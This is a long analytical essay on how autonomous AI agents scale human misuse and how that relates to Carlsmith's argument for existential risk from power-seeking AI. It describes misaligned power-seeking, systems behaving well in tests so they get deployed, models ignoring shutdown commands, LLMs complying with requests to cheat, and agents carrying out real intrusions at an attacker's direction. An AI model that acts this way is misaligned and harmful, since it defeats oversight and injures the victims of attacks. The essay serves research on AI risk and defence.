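# Human misuse scaled through autonomous AI agents, and its place in arguments for existential risk

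## What is the power-seeking argument, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input between steps. Its principal is the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Most principals want ordinary things, such as working software, a tidy inbox or a cheaper flight. Some want to rob or hurt people, and the skills that let an agent complete long, legitimate tasks will often let it complete harmful ones too.

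Misuse is a person's use of an AI system to cause harm that they intend or knowingly risk. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that the people responsible for it did not intend. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, starts from much the same division, which she takes from that year's AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. The summit distinguished misuse risks, such as AI helping a criminal or terrorist with a biological or cyber attack, from risks of losing control over advanced systems that people would want to share their values and intentions.

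A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

The best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe is about misalignment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, breaks this argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. The premises are explicit enough to show which scenarios the argument covers and which it leaves out.

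### The systems in question

Carlsmith starts from the general view that the ability to plan and act towards goals is extremely powerful, so building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". Radioactive contamination from an ordinary industrial accident is hard to clean up, but it doesn't respond to the cleanup by becoming harder to remove. A capable agent whose objectives conflict with those of the people around it might plan how to keep them from stopping it, and might improve that plan as they tried.

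Carlsmith limits the argument to systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. It has strategic awareness if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

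A system can meet some of these conditions and not others. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, can plan, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. A strategically aware planner could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. The conditions don't require a machine to beat humans at everything, but they do require more than the word "agent" implies. A system can book flights or probe a network for weaknesses over many steps without being an APS system.

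Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because it had the right objective and pursued it badly. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a poor presentation.

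Plenty of misaligned behaviour would be harmful without threatening the whole future. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to one town when its designers wanted it to supply two. The dangerous kind is misaligned power-seeking, in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. He relies on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that a strategically aware planner with a faulty objective will, by default, have reasons to want money, computing power, copies of itself and freedom from shutdown, because these help with almost any objective. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might, for instance, produce systems that never consider such plans, though he thinks that would be delicate to achieve.

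### Six premises and a product

The premises concern the period up to 2070. The middle column below gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise, and the right-hand column gives the running product.

| Premise, in plain words | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Probability that this and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
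| 2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in misaligned ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
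| 5. Scaling: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe: that disempowerment drastically and permanently reduces what humanity's future could be worth. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure after the first is a conditional probability. For premise 4, say, Carlsmith supposes that the first three premises have come true and asks how likely the fourth then is. Multiplying a chain of such figures gives the probability that every premise holds:

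P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

With his numbers, the product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The premises need not be independent, because each probability is estimated as if the earlier premises were true. This assumes that a person can imagine those premises being true and adjust properly, and he warns that people may do this badly.

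The two premises at 40% lower the total most. He worries that alignment will be difficult because developers train systems by selecting for good performance on some measure, which gives them little direct control over what the systems end up pursuing. A system might also behave well in tests because good behaviour gets it deployed. But he thinks that selecting hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testing would expose many faults. The premise concerns how a system behaves on the inputs it actually receives, so restricting its abilities and circumstances can help even where its objectives remain imperfect.

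Carlsmith sees a very big gap between failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and failures that scale to the loss of human control over the world. Early failures in weaker systems would act as warnings, and governments and companies might respond with recalls, laws or international agreements. But they might not, and he finds the slow response to climate change a sobering comparison.

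He treats these numbers as rough. When he put low-end and high-end guesses into the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A shorter version with three premises also gave about 5%, although he concedes that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new figures for the separate premises, so readers can examine only the 5% estimate premise by premise.

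His later public statements are even more pessimistic, though less precise. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no date for this estimate, which covers the technology as a whole, and did not derive it from the six premises.

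### What Carlsmith says about people who mean harm

Carlsmith says fairly little about human misuse, and most of what he says explains what his report does and doesn't cover. Near the start, he describes his subject as "a very specific type of worry" and notes that there are other ways to worry about AI, including other ways it might lead to existential catastrophe. Later he separates the broad challenge of making AI go well, much of which he sets aside, from the narrower one of getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend. He grants that designers' intentions "might not be good", but he focuses on the narrower challenge because, if nobody can get AI systems to do what their designers intend, good outcomes will be hard to reach whoever the designers are.

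Carlsmith's definitions follow from this choice. In a footnote, he imagines Bob, who cares only about making as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, a machine with the same goal. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if the attempt kills Bob. Alignment in this sense means that a system pursues its maker's aims, whether or not those aims are decent.

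Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith leaves "intended" behaviour vague and assumes that lying, stealing money and harming humans are generally unintended. That assumption is reasonable enough for a company building a commercial assistant, but it fails for malicious users, such as a thief who has built or altered a system to steal.

Carlsmith also discusses a borderline case, in which a designer thinks a system will probably seek power against the designer's wishes but deploys it anyway. He counts the resulting behaviour as unintended, though he admits that classifying it this way "isn't particularly principled". Misuse includes harm that a person knowingly risks, so this kind of reckless deployment could count as both misuse and unintended behaviour.

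The argument uses human ambition to explain why anyone would release a dangerous system. Carlsmith lists profit, prestige and power among the motives for deployment, whether for the decision-makers themselves, their laboratory or their country. He expects that if a system could win elections or secure military dominance, some people would use it despite the risk. He also expects the number of actors able to build such systems to grow, and the least careful among them to put pressure on the rest. But in all these cases, catastrophe comes when the system escapes its owner's control. An owner who kept control and used the system to dominate everyone else would not make the fourth premise true.

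Criminals and tyrants appear again, in a list of ways a misaligned system might gain influence. It could pay people willing to break the law, or strengthen particular politicians, dictators or terrorists. In these cases the human wrongdoer serves the system's purposes, which reverses the usual relation between person and tool.

Carlsmith deliberately excludes misuse from his 5% estimate, as he states most clearly in a footnote to the final calculation. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not strictly fit all six premises, but he does not include scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking. His first example of an excluded scenario is one in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways". Neither the 5% nor the later revision to more than 10%, which is also an estimate for power-seeking AI, measures the risk from misuse. Hadshar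 likewise restricts her review to the evidence on misaligned power-seeking.

### An agent that does as it is told

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computer network, lock the patient records and demand money for their release. The agent finds a server with an old flaw, obtains an administrator's password, encrypts the records and sends the demand. Surgeons cancel operations and ambulances go elsewhere. The agent has done what the man asked, and it would have stopped halfway if he had told it to.

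The agent did gain power, in access and perhaps money, but it gained it for its user and on his instructions. The company that trained the underlying model presumably didn't want this, and people disagree about whether that makes the episode a kind of misalignment. Still, the agent did what its user intended. Making agents perfectly faithful to their principals would have left the hospital no safer, and might have made the attack more reliable.

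Harm to one hospital falls far short of an existential catastrophe. The harder cases involve many such principals at once, a single group running thousands of operations, or an agent that can help build a weapon that kills on a far larger scale. The six premises of the argument for existential risk may need another step to cover human malice as well as faulty objectives. Alternatively, misuse may need a separate argument, with its own premises and probabilities. Or it may be a lesser risk that could cause terrible harm, even a global catastrophe, but not the permanent loss that "existential" describes.

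## What changes when a person delegates harm to agents instead of using a tool?

Criminals were locking hospital records for ransom before AI agents existed. Without an agent, the man in the hospital example could have bought one program to find servers with old flaws, another to guess passwords and a third to encrypt the files. Each program would have made a step faster, but he would still have had to run it, read its output and decide what to try next. An agent carries out the steps and makes most of the decisions. He states the goal, and if one approach fails, the agent looks for another.

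In delegated misuse, a person sets the goal and agents carry out most of the steps. The boundary with tool use is blurry. A chatbot that writes a script for a hacker to paste into a terminal works much like a tool. If software lets the same model run the script, read the error message and keep trying, the result is an agent. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on how to classify AI risks, the speaker expects that misusing an AI will come to mean telling it to do something autonomously.

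*Law-Following AI* (2025), an article for the *Fordham Law Review*, illustrates the difference with a knife. After a stabbing we blame the stabber, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract it. An agent, unlike an ordinary tool, may be able to recognise a crime and refuse to take part.

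Handing the steps of an attack to agents changes how many attempts an attacker can make, how much skill he needs and how many other people have to cooperate. It may also change how responsible he feels, and it makes many attackers dependent on the same few models.

### Attempts no longer depend on the attacker's hours

A hypothetical operator who works 2,000 hours a year and spends 40 hours on each attempt to break into a company can make 50 attempts a year. If agents do the work, and each attempt requires only half an hour of her time to write instructions and $5 of computing, she can make 4,000 attempts a year at a computing cost of $20,000.

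The $5 is close to one reported price. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites for about $5,000, or roughly $4 each. Each attempt may have been a much smaller job than the 40-hour one imagined here, though.

With eighty times as many attempts, the agents can be far worse at the job than the operator and still pay their way. If one in ten of her own attempts succeeds, she gets five successes a year. Agents would match that with a success rate of one in 800. (The number of attempts is only one factor in expected harm, which also depends on the chance of success and the damage each success does.)

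But breaking into systems is only part of running a cybercrime business. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages to study how people in the cybercrime underground use generative AI. They report that a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses is the dull work of administration, managing customers and cashing out, which police and infrastructure providers try to make harder.

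Suppose, then, that every success costs the operator another 20 hours of her own time for negotiating, collecting the money and laundering it. The number of attempts she can make becomes:

attempts = working hours ÷ (hours per attempt + success rate × hours per success)

| Way of working, with one attempt in ten succeeding | Attempts a year | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, with no time spent on cashing out | 50 | 5 |
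| With agents, with no time spent on cashing out | 4,000 | 400 |
| By hand, with 20 hours of work per success | about 48 | about 5 |
| With agents, with 20 hours of work per success | 800 | 80 |

The extra work hardly matters to someone attacking by hand, but it removes four-fifths of what the agents had made possible. Eliminating the half-hour of instruction would raise the total to only 100 successes. Hughes and colleagues think criminals could gain a good deal from automating logistics and administration, and agents may take over some of the cashing out too. Until they do, the slowest step still done by a person will limit the number of successes.

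Targets also run short. An operator who starts with the richest and worst-defended companies will have to move on to poorer or better-defended ones, and rivals with their own agents will be attacking the same companies. She also needs servers, accounts and ways to receive payment. Hughes and colleagues expect that faster automation would make criminals compete harder for this infrastructure, and for infected machines and customers.

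More attempts also give investigators more chances to catch the operator. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing her, the probability that she is exposed is about 5% after 50 attempts and about 98% after 4,000. Exposure may not worry someone whose government won't arrest her. Defenders can also recognise a mass campaign by its repeated scripts and templates, although generative AI weakens this defence by varying the text each time.

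### The agent brings the skill

A password-guessing program is little use to someone who doesn't know where to point it or what to do once inside. If an agent has that knowledge, a person with a grudge and no training can attempt an attack that used to require years of practice. This could increase the number of people able to carry out attacks, whereas cheaper labour mostly helps those who already could.

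The evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. Hughes and colleagues found that generative AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier in the cybercrime underground. Experienced people used it for routine programming, in place of cheat sheets and copied code. Beginners got little out of "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and having a model write it) because ready-made attack scripts worked better for them.

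Part of the explanation is that beginners could already rent much of the skill that an AI system now offers, because criminals have sold attack tools, customer support and access to hacked machines as services since the 2000s. Programming skill also matters fairly little in cybercrime, and newcomers join forums as much for company and status as for instruction.

The study leaves out organised crime groups and states, covering only the low-level underground, and it describes early adoption of a technology that has kept improving. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that the tools for autonomous attacks had "gotten meaningfully better" over the past year or so. Rented scripts do only what their makers wrote them to do, so agents should help novices most where nobody sells a ready-made method. Forum posts about ordinary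 cybercrime reveal little about those cases.

### Fewer people have to agree

Large crimes usually need several people. Any of them can refuse, lose their nerve, demand a bigger share or go to the police, and a planner who knows this may never start.

*Law-Following AI* compares human accomplices with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that helps those principals. Such an agent would be less likely than a human to inform on its principal in a plea bargain, because it would have no sentence of its own to reduce. Its owner might be able to erase its memory, which would leave investigators with less evidence. It would also lack the impulsiveness that gets many criminals caught. The article is about future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, but a drug gang using them would still need someone to carry the drugs.

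The same reasoning applies to political violence. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of these people. The danger is greatest in the military, where machines could replace soldiers who might refuse an order.

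Researchers can test whether machines are more compliant than people, at least for small wrongs. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating. Most used a task in which a participant sees ten die rolls, reports them and earns one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. Reporting a six every time pays the most, and the researchers call this full cheating.

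In one group of experiments, 390 participants acted as principals, each writing instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent. Another 975 people then served as the human agents and could earn a bonus for matching what the principal wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4 received the same instructions. Neither the people nor the model was told which kind of agent an instruction was meant for.

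Human and AI agents both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the principal wanted them to cheat fully, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. After exclusions, the study had 695 principals and 869 human agents. The human agents complied with 26% of the fully dishonest instructions, and the machine with 61%. In a further die-roll test, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such instructions, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

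These figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often current models comply. Strangers on a survey website also differ from a gang, whose leader picks people for their willingness. Still, the gap between human and machine compliance matters more when a plan needs more participants. If a job required five strangers, and each agreed independently with a probability of 42%, all five would agree about 1% of the time. Five copies of one model will tend to respond alike, so using more copies makes a refusal only slightly more likely.

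### How responsible the principal feels, and looks

In two other experiments, Köbis and colleagues studied the people giving the orders. Some participants reported their own die rolls. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the first experiment, participants assigned to a program had to use it. In the second, they could report for themselves instead, and about half did.

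| How the participant reported the rolls | Participants when delegation was compulsory | Participants when delegation was optional (delegators only, except in the top row) | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| By choosing training examples | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

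The less participants had to spell out the lie, the more often they cheated. Köbis and colleagues explain this as moral distance, because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say, even to themselves, "report a six when I rolled a two". The first experiment assigned people to the conditions at random, so dishonest people choosing to delegate can't explain its result.

The 15% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. They counted only the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial as honest, so a person who idly left it near the middle was counted as a partial cheater. The main findings still held when the researchers used the reported rolls as a continuous measure, and when they relabelled the dial. Between a third and a half of the people who used the dial set it to full cheating.

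People usually instruct today's agents in words, and the results for written instructions are less dramatic. About a quarter of those in the die-roll task asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account, which is close to the rate for explicit rules. Principals did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In the tax game, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans 85.0%, a small difference. But a written instruction such as "get me as much money as you can" can be as vague as a dial. It leaves the agent to work out the dishonest part, and may tempt people in much the same way.

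People delegated selfishly to other people before AI existed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals tended to pick the human agents who would give least to others. But delegating to machines can also make people more cooperative, as the paper's title indicates, so the direction of the effect depends on the situation.

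It is harder to show that principals *feel* less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern. The evidence on whether principals *look* less responsible to others is mixed, and much of it suggests the opposite. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a laboratory experiment in which participants could punish people who had delegated a task, reports in its subtitle that artificial agents "may help to evade punishment". In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could pay to punish real people who had acted selfishly after taking advice. They held those who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished both equally.

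Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar tendency in four studies with about 1,800 participants. They described a harmful mistake in a bank's lending team and left it unclear who had caused it. Participants rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they had to imagine being the human member, although nothing in the story showed that this person had done anything wrong. This was apparently because people saw the AI as less autonomous. If so, the effect may shrink as agents come to seem more independent. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged unfair offers less acceptable from a machine acting for someone than from a human.

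None of these experiments involved serious crime. An extortionist who has already decided to ruin strangers probably doesn't need an agent to ease his conscience. Moral distance seems more likely to matter for ordinary people, who might let an agent fudge a tax return or invent a review when they would hesitate to do it themselves. Delegation could therefore lead to a lot more petty dishonesty without increasing the number of people who want to commit mass murder.

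### Everyone uses the same few models

Gangs that use the same model share its weaknesses and its refusals, whereas gangs with human members each have different weaknesses. If someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, others can copy it within minutes. When the company that runs the model blocks the jailbreak, it stops working for everyone who relied on it.

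Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly use mainstream products, since almost nobody in the underground could build an advanced model from scratch, and found encouraging evidence that the safeguards on those products were limiting new kinds of harm. Of the five changes, only this one could leave defenders better off, because a developer can change a product's safeguards for all its users at once, while police cannot change the character of every potential human accomplice.

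A single fix may still be hard to write. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings in the models' instructions: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the die roll was dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting it. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the three. In the die-roll task, the other three models still complied with most requests to cheat, except when the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. A company can add such a prohibition automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing to forbid it.

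Fixes also don't reach copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Ji told Forlini that attackers can turn to open models of similar ability, which may be harder to set up but cost less. An attacker who can switch models needs only one that will carry out the task.

### Mistakes, traces and disobedience

Agents can fail at the harmful tasks they are given. *Law-Following AI* described the agents of 2025 as "brittle and unreliable in various respects", and Hughes and colleagues expect that even a highly automated criminal economy will still need some human labour, because its tools will be unreliable and improvised. A failed attempt matters little if it goes unnoticed, but the consequences can be serious if it alerts the target, or if an agent sent to hold a hospital's records for ransom destroys the only key that could restore them.

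Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An agent may keep a record of its instructions and of every command it ran, whereas a spoken order leaves no record. This seems to contradict the claim that AI accomplices have erasable memories, but much depends on where the agent runs. An operator can wipe her own computer but not the records of a company that hosts the model and takes her payments.

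An agent may also disobey a criminal, as some did even in the cheating experiments. In *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, Boland (2025) discusses safety tests in which language models appeared to ignore shutdown commands or do ethically doubtful or illicit things, and he interprets this behaviour as an early sign of ethical reasoning. If he is right, some agents might one day refuse a criminal's order on moral grounds. But the same behaviour could come from faulty objectives, and an agent that ignores its owner's command to stop could make an attack worse. A plain refusal is more useful to the victim, though the operator can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or try another model. An operator who can make thousands of attempts can still succeed when many of them are refused.

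## How much of a cyberattack do agents now carry out for their users?

Security companies and AI developers documented more than a dozen real attacks by agents between November 2025 and November 2026. In most, a person chose the targets and the goal, and agents did nearly all the remaining work. The agents' success varied widely. One operator's agents tried more than 460 targets and got into none without help, while another's got into 10 of 19.

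### The first campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. People in the group picked the targets. Claude then handled most of the tasks, from surveying the targets and finding weaknesses to breaking in and copying data, according to The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks*. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group breached several of its targets, including large technology companies and government agencies, according to a passage of Anthropic's report reproduced in *CTC-1002* (2025), a post on the Spanish-language security blog El lado del mal.

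A share of the tactical work is hard to interpret because every step counts equally, whatever its importance. Deciding to spy on a ministry is one step, while looking for a way into its network might take thousands. The group's members could have done 10% of the work and still made every decision that turned the campaign into espionage. Outsiders also can't check the figure because, as The Express Tribune pointed out, Anthropic published a detailed narrative but not the technical data behind it.

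A case from June 2026 is better evidence of what unskilled people can do, because its records include both the attacker's instructions and the agents' work, which forum posts rarely do. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which one attacker had used Claude Code and Codex, coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he often gave vague instructions and left Claude to find exposed services, look for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. One attacker's success doesn't overturn Hughes and colleagues' finding that beginners got little out of AI.

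Another attacker had much less success with an agent. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who sent orders by chat message to an agent running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The agent searched for targets, found tools and started attacks by itself. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the agent tried more than 460 targets without compromising any, and that the operator compromised all three confirmed victims manually. The operator had also set up Claude Code and Codex but attacked with neither, probably because of their providers' controls. The poor result may therefore reflect the limits of the DeepSeek model more than those of agents in general.

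That same month, agents apparently broke into Taiwanese government systems. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that in about four days the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over more than 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable sells security products, but it writes that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack. If so, this is one of the few cases with confirmation from the victim.

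More reports soon followed. In September the security firm Hunt.io published *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), its second account in three months of an intruder working with commercial AI models. According to CyberInsider, Google described a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Reuters mentions two cases from the Israeli firm Gambit Security. In one, Russian-speaking extortionists used Cursor, a commercial coding tool, to break into seven organisations. In the other, agents helped to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies breached in the second case at 27 or more, and adds that they were online retailers.

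### The Cairn operator

The most detailed public figures come from a campaign that a researcher watched as it happened. In early October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge began finding copies of Cairn that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Cairn is a free program that coordinates several AI agents working on one problem. According to NorForge, as reported in PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026), the user supplies a target and an objective, and the agents look for weaknesses and try to break in. Cairn's author has said that it was never intended for harmful hacking.

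Fagerland found about two dozen copies in malicious use. The busiest attacker was a Chinese-speaking operator who, from 25 September, used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. The instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. That many characters can hold a short paragraph's worth of English (*Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*, 2026). By the middle of October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100.

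Successful break-ins took about 23 hours on average, and one project ran for over five days. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, told Reuters that some of the agents' solutions impressed him. When the agents found no way into one big company's main application, they searched for other systems connected with it. After hours of trial and error, they reported breaking into one of those. Fagerland had assumed that agents like these would need at least some supervision.

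He estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Spread over 1,200 sites, that is the $4 or so per attempt mentioned earlier. The cost per success and the success rate follow in the same way:

cost per success = $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50

success rate = 100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8%

The $50 includes failed attempts, since the operator paid for about 12 attempts for each one that worked. NorForge's own average was about $5 per task, including failed and abandoned tasks, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian news report. NorForge counted projects rather than websites, and this operator launched 1,139 projects, which works out to about $4.40 per attempt. Rounding probably explains most of the remaining difference. NorForge also gave a success rate of about 10%, but this is an average across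 three groups of attackers with different goals.

The $5,000 is a rough estimate. NorForge had no usage data to calculate it from, and the figure covers only the AI, as Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, notes. Servers and the operator's time would add to it. The price also depends heavily on the model. Fagerland inferred from a label in the records that the operator had paired Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model. At ten times the token price, the same campaign would have cost $50,000, or $500 per success. Other criminals may pay less than the list price, because there is a market in stolen access to models.

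The operator probably gained more from running many agents for long hours than from their speed. A hundred successes at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks for one person. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, or some 500 hours, so agents must have been working on an average of four or five of the eventual successes at any one time, as well as on the sites where they failed. A skilled human might have needed far less than 23 hours for some of these sites, but could not have worked on five of them at once, day and night.

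It is much less clear what the operator gained from the break-ins. The operator probably wanted lasting access to the shops and their payment systems for later theft, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*. Reuters independently reviewed the operator's activity and identified victims, but could not establish how much data had left their systems. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacked site held only product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was looking into a possible attack on a supplier's website, and two smaller businesses confirmed that the hacker had got in. This is more outside confirmation than most such reports receive, though it covers only a few of the hundred or so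 victims.

### How much the people still did

A week after NorForge published its findings, TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, described three operations against organisations in Japan. In the most automated one, the operator divided the work, from surveying targets to writing reports, among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports at least 19 identifiable target organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI says these organisations "were subjected to validation activity", which means that the system checked them for usable weaknesses, not that the agents broke into all 19.

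People led the other two operations. In one, an operator used a language model to speed up planning and toolmaking, and stole land and business records, login details and email data over 24 days in August and September. In the other, an experienced attacker used AI only to develop scripts and tools. TrendAI found no evidence that the same person ran all three operations. A large number of agents is a poor guide to harm here, since the clearest account of stolen data comes from an operation led by a person.

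The attackers in Unit 42's second case, published in November, were much more successful than those in its July case. One Chinese-speaking operator, or a small team, used Cairn to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The targets included semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. The operator often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal. The agents broke into or extracted data from 10 of the organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). At an American teachers' union, the software logged access to more than a million member records.

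The success rate in Unit 42's case was about 53%, against 8% for the operator Fagerland watched. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or extraction of data, while Fagerland's operator wanted to run commands on the victims' servers. The people in Unit 42's case also did more than write one-line goals. They retried some resistant targets with a stronger model, and at least one task came with network addresses and shared passwords that someone had already collected, which let the agent skip much of the work.

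On 16 November, Google reported something closer to full automation. Its analysts found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its owner had left exposed. The program used several language models to turn newly published security fixes into attacks on sites that had not yet installed them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google's claim that it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Someone had still built the program, chosen its purpose and connected the models. Evidence from the victims suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

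The exposed server also held data stolen from victims. Google did not establish that the data came from exploit_agent's attacks, and it did not disclose how many organisations the operator had hit, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out. The discovery is good evidence that somebody built such a system and used it against real websites, but it gives little indication of how often the system worked.

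A week later, Amazon published an account of another Cairn user, whom it linked to China. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to get control of a machine. They failed for nearly a full day, spending about 16 hours on one server and more than six on guessing passwords. Then they found a previously unknown flaw in an open-source medical imaging program, going from studying the program to placing files on the server in about 11 minutes. According to Help Net Security's summary, the operator intervened for only one session, to give the agents a route into a second university and direct them to other machines there.

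### What tests on simulated networks add

Reports of real attacks rarely describe how well defended the victims were, and researchers often have to guess which model an attacker used. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, controls both the defences and the model by testing agents on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine.

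| Model | Date | Result on the 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Completed no attempts; averaged 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; averaged 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |
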